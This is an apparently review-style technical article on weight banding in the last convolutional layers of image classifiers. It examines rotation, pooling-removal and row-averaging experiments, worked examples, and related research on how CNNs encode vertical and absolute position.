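Each $h_k$ is a weighted group of input channels, and each $s_k$ is a small grid that gives the strength of that group at every position of the kernel. The three grids become the red, green and blue parts of one image. In ordinary NMF, neither $s_k$ nor $h_k$ may contain negative numbers, so factors can add up but not cancel. Trained weights are often negative, so the researchers use a one-sided version, which restricts only one of them this way.

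The following 3×3 neuron has four input channels:

```
           A         B         C         D
top      3 3 3     0 0 0     0 0 0    -1 0 1
middle   0 0 0     3 3 3     0 0 0    -1 0 1
bottom   0 0 0     0 0 0     3 3 3    -1 0 1
```

Three factors can reproduce A, B and C exactly. These channels account for 81 of the 87 units of squared weight, or 93%, so the best approximation leaves out D. If A is red, B green and C blue, the picture has three perfectly even stripes and doesn't show that the neuron distinguishes left from right through channel D.

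A real neuron has hundreds of channels, and many small weights like those of D could add up to a considerable effect. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of a network's behaviour depends on its small weights. *Weight Banding* doesn't report how much of the weights the three factors capture.

The display can also make neurons look more alike than they are. Petrov and colleagues factorize each neuron's weights separately, then use a rule of thumb to match the colours across neurons. Two neurons with a red stripe at the top may therefore use different input channels there. The researchers also sort the neurons so that the most similar pictures are side by side. The pictures are good evidence that many neurons have the same spatial layout, but not that they detect the same things.

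Multiplying weights across two steps can also hide detail. For example, high-low frequency detectors with opposite orientations both excite neuron 345 of mixed3b, the boundary detector described earlier. *Visualizing Weights* shows that multiplying the weights through to conv2d2 cancels these two effects, so a fine-texture neuron there appears to have almost no influence. Differences between left and right in a late layer could cancel in the same way, making its stripes look cleaner than the computation is.

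However, the method does not create the stripes, since it shows varied spatial patterns in mixed3a and mixed4d and no bands in AlexNet. A different summary can also hide bands. The mean kernel, which Alsallakh and colleagues used to measure symmetry, has the values 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in every row of the example, so it changes from left to right and has no horizontal stripes.

### Where the bands appear

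Petrov and colleagues found bands in the last spatial convolutions of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. A 1×1 kernel has no rows to compare, so in InceptionV1's mixed5b block only the 3×3 and 5×5 branches can have bands. Those two branches contain half of the block's 1,024 neurons. In ResNet50 the bands are in the last 3×3 layer. *Visualizing Weights* describes them more broadly as a feature of the last few layers in networks with global average pooling.

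Petrov and colleagues attribute AlexNet's lack of bands to the absence of pooling between its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers, which allows the network to treat each position differently. The weights of its first fully connected layer do vary strongly with vertical position.

But global average pooling doesn't explain why VGG19 has bands and AlexNet does not, because neither network has it. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a max-pooling layer after AlexNet's fifth and last convolution. VGG19 in its usual form also has max pooling over small windows at the same point. The networks also differ in depth, kernel sizes and much else, so researchers have to change one network at a time to find out what causes the bands.

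### The simplified network

Petrov and colleagues built a small classifier to study the cause of weight banding. It has six groups of convolutions separated by L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum or mean of the squared values in each window. The last convolutional layer, 5b, produces 512 maps of 7×7 values. Global average pooling reduces each map to one number, and a fully connected layer turns the resulting 512 numbers into 1,001 outputs.

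The researchers trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. They used batches of 512 images for the first 30 epochs and 1,024 for the rest. Every layer except the final one had batch normalization, which rescales its values during training. The network reliably developed bands in layer 5b, and it usually developed them in the two layers before it too.

Three changes had a visible effect on the bands:

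| Change | Values entering the final layer | Weights in the final layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 0.5 million | Horizontal bands in 5b |
| Images turned by 90° | 512 | 0.5 million | Vertical bands in 5b |
| Averaging along each row only | 3,584 | 3.6 million | No obvious bands in 5b, clear bands in 5a |
| No pooling | 25,088 | 25.1 million | No bands in 5b |

Banding persisted through all the other modifications they made to the network, so it is fairly robust, and most of the evidence about its cause comes from the three changes in the table.

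### Turning the images

Petrov and colleagues rotated the training images to rule out a bug or a numerical problem, and the stripes rotated with the images. Stripes caused by a fault in the training code or the display would probably have stayed horizontal.

This experiment is the cleanest because the network had the same layers, number of weights and pooling as before. The direction of the bands must therefore come from the images. The experiment also rules out an explanation based on the architecture alone, because the network treats rows and columns alike.

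The result does not show which property of the images causes the banding. Photographs have a consistent up and down, with sky usually above ground, but image augmentation could also contribute. Random left-right flips, which are common in training, make the difference between left and right less informative. If the images were flipped before they were rotated, the axis of the flips would have rotated with the photographs, and the experiment could not separate the two influences. If they were flipped afterward, the flips would have swapped the top and bottom of the original scenes, and the vertical bands would be evidence against flips as the cause.

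Nor does the experiment explain why there are bands at all. AlexNet learned from upright ImageNet photographs too, and it has none.

### Removing the pooling

Without global average pooling, the fully connected layer receives all 49 positions of every map separately. The bands disappeared from layer 5b when pooling was removed, and Petrov and colleagues consider this "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling after the last convolution causes them.

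However, removing the pooling changes several things at once. With pooling, the score for category $j$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_c v_{jc}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_p x_c(p)$$

where $x_c(p)$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $p$. Raising that value by 1 changes the score by $v_{jc}/49$, whatever the position. Without pooling, each position has a weight of its own:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_c \sum_p v_{jc}(p)\,x_c(p)$$

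The network can now use a neuron as evidence for one category at the top of the image and for another at the bottom. The training signal reaching 5b, which was previously the same everywhere, now also varies by position. Both changes result directly from giving the classifier access to position, so they are part of what the experiment was meant to test.

The number of weights is a more serious confound. The fully connected layer had 49 times as many weights as before, and the network overfitted, learning its training photographs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Lin and colleagues had proposed global average pooling partly to prevent overfitting, since an average has no weights to overfit. The bands may have disappeared because information about position became available, because the network overfitted, or for both reasons.

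Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would keep the pooling but train on far fewer photographs, so that the network overfits anyway. If the bands still appeared, overfitting alone would not explain their loss. The other would remove the pooling but restrict the fully connected layer enough to prevent overfitting.

### Averaging only along rows

Petrov and colleagues also averaged each row of the final maps separately. The classifier then receives seven numbers per channel, one for each height in the image, which give it vertical position but not horizontal position. It needs only seven times the original number of weights.

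The bands seemed to disappear from 5b, as expected if the pooling of vertical position causes them. But the researchers were surprised to find clear bands in layer 5a, similar to those in the original network's 5b. They describe the bands as reappearing in 5a, but the original network usually had bands in the layers before 5b too, so the bands in 5a may have remained after a change that affected only the last layer.

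Either way, the result suggests that banding does more than make up for the loss of vertical position in the final pooling step. If that were its only function, giving the classifier access to all seven rows should have made it unnecessary in 5a as well. Perhaps earlier pooling layers also encourage banding, or perhaps the bands in 5a provide 5b with combinations of features at different heights that are useful regardless of what position information the final layer receives.

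Averaging each column instead would be a natural control. The final layer would have the same 3.6 million weights, but the network would keep horizontal position and lose vertical position. If 5b kept its bands, access to vertical position, not the extra weights, would explain why the bands disappeared when the network averaged each row.

### Repeating the changes in standard networks

To check that these effects were not limited to the small network, Petrov and colleagues trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. They trained a normal version of each, a version on images rotated by 90 degrees, and a version without the pooling before its fully connected layers.

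| Network | Images turned by 90° | Pooling removed |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Bands turned | Bands disappeared |
| ResNet50 | Bands turned | Bands disappeared, according to Petrov and colleagues |
| VGG19 | Bands turned | Bands remained, much as before |

All three networks responded to rotation, so the influence of the images is well established. The effect of pooling is less certain. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that VGG19 still had bands after the pooling was removed. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with them about ResNet50 in his Alignment Newsletter. He thought the published pictures of that network without pooling still showed bands, though weaker ones. If he is right, removing the pooling eliminated the bands in only one of the three standard networks.

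*Weight Banding* does not make entirely clear which layer was removed from VGG19. The text refers to the pooling operation before the fully connected layers, while the figure labels it global average pooling. If it was VGG19's usual max pooling, the fully connected layers already received a coarse grid of positions, and the network had bands anyway. If global average pooling had been added to this version, removing it should have eliminated the bands if it caused them, but it didn't. Either way, VGG19 has bands without global average pooling, so such pooling is not necessary for them, though it may still cause them in other networks.

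### Measuring the bands

The disagreement about ResNet50 arose because people judged the bands by eye. Petrov and colleagues also clustered normalized weights from their experiments to compare the types of banding and how common each was, but the clusters do not give a simple measure of how strong the banding is.

One could calculate such a measure from all the weights, without reducing them to three colours. Let $\bar w_c$ be the average of the kernel from channel $c$, and $\bar w_c(y)$ the average of its row $y$. The proportion of the variation within the kernels that is due to differences between rows is

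$$R = \frac{\sum_{c,y,x}\big(\bar w_c(y)-\bar w_c\big)^2}{\sum_{c,y,x}\big(w_c(y,x)-\bar w_c\big)^2}$$

In the four-channel example, A, B and C each contribute 18 to both the numerator and the denominator. D contributes 0 to the numerator and 6 to the denominator, so $R = 54/60$, or 90%. The same calculation for columns gives 10%. A perfectly banded neuron would score 100% for rows and 0% for columns.

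Even for independent random weights of equal variance, the expected row and column shares are each about 25% for a 3×3 kernel and 17% for a 5×5 kernel. Comparing the row and column shares in ResNet50 before and after pooling is removed would show how much banding remained. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether a difference between two networks is larger than the usual variation between runs.

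### Newer convolutional networks

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments in newer convolutional networks. Suitable networks are common. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) notes that most convolutional classifiers proposed after VGG end in global average pooling, which merges 49 values per channel when the final map is 7×7 and 256 when it is 16×16. Training one network on images of several sizes could therefore test whether pooling more values produces stronger bands.

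In the closest later work, *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022), Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied kernels for other reasons and did not mention bands. They examined several families of networks, including MobileNets, EfficientNets and RegNet, and found that kernels in the last layers often resemble blur filters, which average neighbouring values with most weight at the centre. They linked this to the global pooling that follows.

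Their work is weak evidence that bands are absent, because many of these networks use depthwise convolutions. In a depthwise convolution, each kernel reads a single input channel, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. NMF has no set of channels to reduce in such a kernel. Bands could still arise from the two steps together. If $d_c(y,x)$ is the depthwise kernel of channel $c$ and $m_{bc}$ is the weight with which the 1×1 convolution passes that channel to neuron $b$, the combined weight is

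$$w_{bc}(y,x) = m_{bc}\,d_c(y,x)$$

Suppose the kernel for the sky channel has its weight along the top row and the kernel for the grass channel has its weight along the bottom row. A neuron that adds the two channels is banded, though neither kernel contains the whole pattern. To look for bands, researchers would have to apply NMF to these combined weights. The architecture limits the possible patterns, because every neuron that uses the sky channel receives it through the same kernel, and only the scaling differs between neurons.

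Zhang and colleagues took a network whose other depthwise kernels were already fixed and replaced the learned kernels of its last depthwise layer with a fixed set of six edge detectors and two blur filters. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%, so the network hardly depended on the exact shape of those last kernels. It may still have benefited from bands, because a 1×1 convolution can combine edge and blur kernels into patterns that compare one row with another.

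ConvNeXt and ConvMixer, two networks with large depthwise kernels, may be better places to look for weight banding. ConvNeXt's depthwise kernels are usually 7×7, and according to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), they are the only part of each block that combines information from different positions. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows samples of ConvMixer's kernels at increasing depths. The early kernels are concentrated in a small area and the later ones use their full size, but the paper does not describe any bands.

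Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, analysed how the weights at different positions vary together across the kernels of both networks. They describe kernels whose weights are largest near the centre and correlated with their neighbours, a pattern that spreads out with depth. This differs from what banding should produce, which is weights that vary together more within rows than within columns. They also generated initial weights from a formula that treats rows and columns alike. Networks that started from these weights usually performed at least as well as those that started from the statistics of trained kernels.

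These results suggest that a strong difference between rows and columns is not a general property of such kernels. They are weaker evidence about the last layer, where Trockman and colleagues note that variance stops following its usual increase with depth. Most of their training experiments also used CIFAR-10, whose images are small, and a good starting point for training need not resemble the final weights.

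### Implications for network design

Petrov and colleagues do not consider banding clearly good or bad. They interpret the rotation experiment as evidence that the bands encode useful information about the images, but if that information could pass through the network more efficiently, the channels might be free to represent relationships between features without also tracking position. They recommend no change to existing architectures and value the result mainly as an example of a consistent link between a design decision and the trained weights, although the VGG19 exception makes that link less consistent than their summary suggests.

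## Whether weight banding preserves vertical position

According to *Weight Banding*, the stripes may preserve spatial information "as it gets lost through various pooling operations". The argument has four steps:

1. The vertical arrangement of features, such as sky above grass, helps to classify photographs.
2. Averaging each feature map discards this arrangement.
3. A banded filter can record what lies above what before the averaging.
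4. Training therefore favours banded filters in the layers before the pooling.

The banding experiments support some of these steps better than others:

| Claim | Support from the experiments | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical arrangement helps | The bands turn when the training images turn | Whether accuracy depends on the arrangement |
| Averaging discards it | None needed for a single map, since a mean has no position | Whether the set of channels retains it |
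| Banded filters record it | The weights vary from row to row but hardly within a row | Whether the network uses what the bands record |
| Pooling makes training favour them | Bands disappeared from the simplified network's last layer without pooling | Whether lost position or overfitting was the cause |

The rotation experiment shows that training responds to a difference between the vertical and horizontal directions of photographs, but not that the resulting bands improve accuracy. One test would be to compare two changes to the late kernels of a trained network. Replacing every weight with the mean of its column would remove the bands by making the rows identical, while replacing every weight with the mean of its row would leave them intact. If the bands carry useful information, the first change should lower accuracy much more than the second.

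### Position in image datasets

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, observe that people tend to take pictures with the sky at the top and sofas at the bottom. They don't measure how much this helps a classifier. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, come closer to doing so. A vision transformer adds a list of numbers, called a position embedding, to each patch of the image to indicate where the patch belongs. The researchers estimate how much the embeddings contribute to the output by shuffling them between patches. With $\phi_P$ for this contribution and $\phi_I$ for that of the image itself, their score is

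$$\text{Position-SHAP} = \frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P + \phi_I}$$

The score was low for satellite images, which have no preferred framing, and high for pictures of house numbers, where the network must read only the middle digit. Three sets of ordinary photographs fell in between, and a transformer trained on ImageNet scored about 0.2. Removing the embeddings raised accuracy on satellite images but lowered it on ordinary photographs and even more on house numbers.

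Position therefore helps to classify photographs, but these results don't isolate the effect of vertical position. Bruintjes and van Gemert attribute the middling scores mainly to photographers' habit of centring their subject. Shuffling the embeddings also disrupts vertical and horizontal position together, and it removes information about which patches are neighbours, which a transformer needs for any image. Comparing shuffles within columns to shuffles within rows would show whether vertical position matters more.

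### What averaging loses and a banded filter keeps

Take a column of four cells in which a feature is present in the top two or the bottom two. The plain mean is 1/2 either way, because global average pooling, as Lin and colleagues put it, "sums out the spatial information". Now let a filter subtract each cell from the one above it, and average the three results after rectification (ReLU):

| Column, top to bottom | Plain mean | Differences | After ReLU | Mean after ReLU |
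|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1/2 | 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the means are 1/3 and −1/3. They still differ, but only because of the cells at the ends. If the cells are $x_1$ to $x_4$, the three differences add up to

$$(x_1 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_3) + (x_3 - x_4) = x_1 - x_4$$

The middle cells cancel, so the mean doesn't depend on them. If the layer pads the column with a zero at each end, the end cells cancel too, and the mean of the five differences is 0 for every column.

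Padding also defeats the rectified version of this particular filter. It responds wherever the feature lies above an empty cell, and the zero below the column counts as empty, so both columns now give 1/5. A filter that compares two features doesn't have this problem. Suppose it adds the sky value of the upper cell to the grass value of the lower cell and subtracts 1, so that the result is positive only if both are present. With the same padding, the means are:

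| Column, top to bottom | With ReLU | Without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, sky, grass, grass | 1/5 | −1/5 |
| Grass, grass, sky, sky | 0 | −1/5 |
| Sky, grass, grass, grass | 1/5 | −1/5 |

The general reason is that averaging and convolution are both linear. Apart from effects at the borders and the constant, the mean output of a filter without rectification is

$$\bar y = \sum_a \Big(\sum_u K_a(u)\Big)\,\bar x_a$$

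where $K_a(u)$ is the weight from channel $a$ at offset $u$ and $\bar x_a$ is that channel's mean. Moving a weight from the top row of the kernel to the bottom row leaves the inner sum unchanged, so the bands would have no effect. Rectification prevents this, because it removes the negative results before they can cancel the positive ones. InceptionV1 rectifies the output of its last convolutions before averaging it, so its banded filters can record vertical order.

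A filter that detects sky above grass needs sky weights at the top and grass weights at the bottom. If a layer contains many such comparisons in both directions, its weights should be balanced between top and bottom overall. This fits the report by Alsallakh and colleagues that mean kernels tend to become more symmetric in successive layers, especially in VGG-based networks. However, a layer without bands could also have a symmetric mean kernel.

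### Relative and absolute position

The sky-and-grass filter outputs 1/5 no matter where the horizon is, so it captures relative position (sky is above grass) but not absolute position (sky fills the top half of the picture).

Kayhan and van Gemert separated the two in an experiment with coloured blocks. A small network had to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom, so the network could use either the order or the height. One set of test images kept this arrangement and another reversed it. The researchers also varied how the network handled the border. In full convolution, the layer adds enough zeros for every weight in the kernel to reach every pixel.

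| Border | Same heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network relied almost entirely on absolute height, even though it ended in global max pooling. With full convolution, it could not use height but still identified the order in nine out of ten images. Filters can therefore encode relative order in a form that survives global pooling, as the banding hypothesis requires. However, the order here was horizontal, and the network used max pooling rather than average pooling.

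### Absolute position from the image border

Although a convolutional layer applies the same kernel everywhere, the border lets it detect absolute position. For example, a filter might copy into each cell the value of the cell below. If a feature is in the bottom cell of a four-cell column, the filter's output is 0 0 1 0. If the feature is in the top cell, there is no cell above to receive the copy, so the output is 0 0 0 0. The mean output is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Kayhan and van Gemert found that a network with a single 5×5 kernel could perfectly distinguish a picture in the top left corner from the same picture in the bottom right.

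The signal also reaches far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert added increasingly wide black borders to such pictures, and a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels. That is further than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is from the nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels. Frozen networks trained on ImageNet detected location further from the edge than frozen networks with random weights, so ordinary training strengthens the signal.

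Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, trained a small module to predict each pixel's coordinates from the feature maps of frozen ImageNet networks. The correlation between predicted and true vertical position was 0.82 for VGG16 and 0.95 for ResNet-152, and for horizontal position it was 0.74 and 0.93. When the module received the photographs directly, the correlation was only 0.13 for vertical position and 0.01 for horizontal. Plain black images gave similar results to photographs, so the networks did not need visible sky or ground to encode vertical position.

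The researchers trained a five-layer VGG network with each type of padding. The correlation for horizontal position was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding and about 0.2 with mirrored values or no padding. Zero padding is therefore a major source of information about absolute position, though not necessarily the only one.

Some neurons specialize in detecting the border. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activations along an edge of the map differ sharply from those elsewhere. They found that roughly 2% of the neurons in three networks met their criterion. Most of these neurons responded to a single edge:

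| Network | Top | Bottom | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 7 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 32 | 8 | 10 |

In both networks, detectors for the top and bottom edges outnumber those for the sides, mostly because so many detect the bottom edge. Uneven padding at strided layers can't explain this, since it exposes kernels to zeros at the top and left. The imbalance fits the idea that vertical position is more informative than horizontal position, but the counts come from one trained copy of each network and depend on the chosen threshold.

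ResNet-50's predictions seldom depend on these neurons. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave its 81 border detectors mirrored padding instead of zero padding, the predicted category changed for only 67 of the 5,000 most affected images. Some information about the border may have remained, however, because the other neurons still received zero padding.

### Position in the averaged channels

Global averaging merges the positions within each channel, but different channels can still respond to different places. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolution had one channel per cell, and each channel's mean was the score for its cell. The network identified the correct cell every time, even with 49 cells.

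A second network shuffled the channel means before a final linear layer. The researchers also trained both networks to classify the object in the photograph into one of ten categories.

| Grid | Location | Location, shuffled | Location by chance | Object | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% | 11.1% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% | 4.0% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

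Islam and colleagues conclude that the encoding of position depends mainly on the order of the channels, and that the encoding of the object's category largely does not. The first claim is sound, but it also applies to any other information that a network stores by activating one channel instead of another. Shuffling makes such information harder to read because each input to the final layer no longer always comes from the same channel. The shuffled network can still use properties that don't depend on order. For example, it could learn a different sum of the channel means for each answer, but these sums become harder to tell apart as the number of answers grows.

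The contrast with object recognition is also weakened because the two tasks have different numbers of possible answers. The larger grids have 25 or 49 locations, but there are always ten object categories. The fairest comparison is the 3×3 grid, which has nine locations. Shuffling lowered accuracy on that grid by 21 percentage points for location and 9 for objects, a much smaller gap than on the 7×7 grid. Repeating the experiment with 49 object categories would show how much of the remaining contrast is due to position.

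The first network was trained to predict location, so Islam and colleagues also tested a frozen ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet. They trained only a 1×1 convolution, followed by averaging, to predict the location from its features. Both operations are linear, so this is equivalent to predicting the location from the channel means. The prediction worked, and, as before, shuffling the channels made the location much harder to recover. The channel means of an ordinary classifier therefore contain information about absolute position, at least for a picture on a black background.

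Some networks also use this information. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, Islam and colleagues removed the 500 channels whose means changed most when the image was flipped from left to right. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 74.0% to 64.7%, but only to 70.5% when they removed 500 random channels instead. Flipping from left to right selects channels that are sensitive to horizontal position, so the result is only weak evidence about vertical position.

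### How borders and channels relate to the bands

Position coding by channel explains how a network could use the output of a banded filter. Averaging reduces the activations of a neuron that detects sky above grass to a single number with its own weights in the final layer, so the classifier can use this arrangement like any other feature. A banded neuron is thus one example of position coding by channel. The hypothesis should therefore be that averaging discards the position of activations within a channel, since the set of channels can still retain position.

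The border instead provides information about absolute position, which may partly replace relative position in upright photographs. A network that detects sky near the top edge and grass near the bottom edge can often infer that the sky is above the grass. But absolute position is a poor substitute when the relevant parts can appear at any height, as with a head above a body. Islam and colleagues explicitly set relative position aside as a separate line of research, so their results don't make bands unnecessary.

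Bands can also carry absolute position through their interaction with the map's border. In InceptionV1's last block, the 5×5 kernels slide over a 7×7 map with two rows of padding above and two below. A kernel with all its weight in its top row reads the map two rows above its own position, so it never reads rows 6 and 7, while a kernel with all its weight in its bottom row never reads rows 1 and 2. Subtracting one kernel's average output from the other's therefore gives a rough measure of whether a feature is high or low in the image, even without rectification.

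We can't tell from the bands alone which kind of position a network uses. Training the simplified network with full convolution would help distinguish the kinds. If the bands remained, the network would not need them to detect the border.

### Row averaging and VGG19

One result from the banding experiments doesn't fit the idea that bands merely make up for the final averaging. Layer 5a of the simplified network had clear bands even when the network averaged only along rows, which preserves vertical position. These bands make more sense if relative order is useful in its own right. A detector for sky above grass works at any height, whereas a final layer with separate weights for each row has to combine evidence from fixed heights. But this doesn't explain why 5a had bands and 5b lost them.

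The other is that VGG19 has bands even though its fully connected layers can use absolute position. The phrase "various pooling operations" might cover this case, because VGG19 also has max pooling between its blocks of convolutions, and each pooling step discards some detail about position. But AlexNet has max pooling between its early convolutions too, and it has no bands. VGG19 is therefore an exception if only the final pooling matters, and AlexNet is one if any pooling is enough.

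Both networks are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which late convolutions often learn to record vertical order because it is informative, and pooling before the classifier makes this more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient. This version predicts that, whatever the type of pooling, the layer would no longer favour horizontal stripes over vertical ones if the simplified network were trained on photographs randomly rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, because neither direction would then be special.
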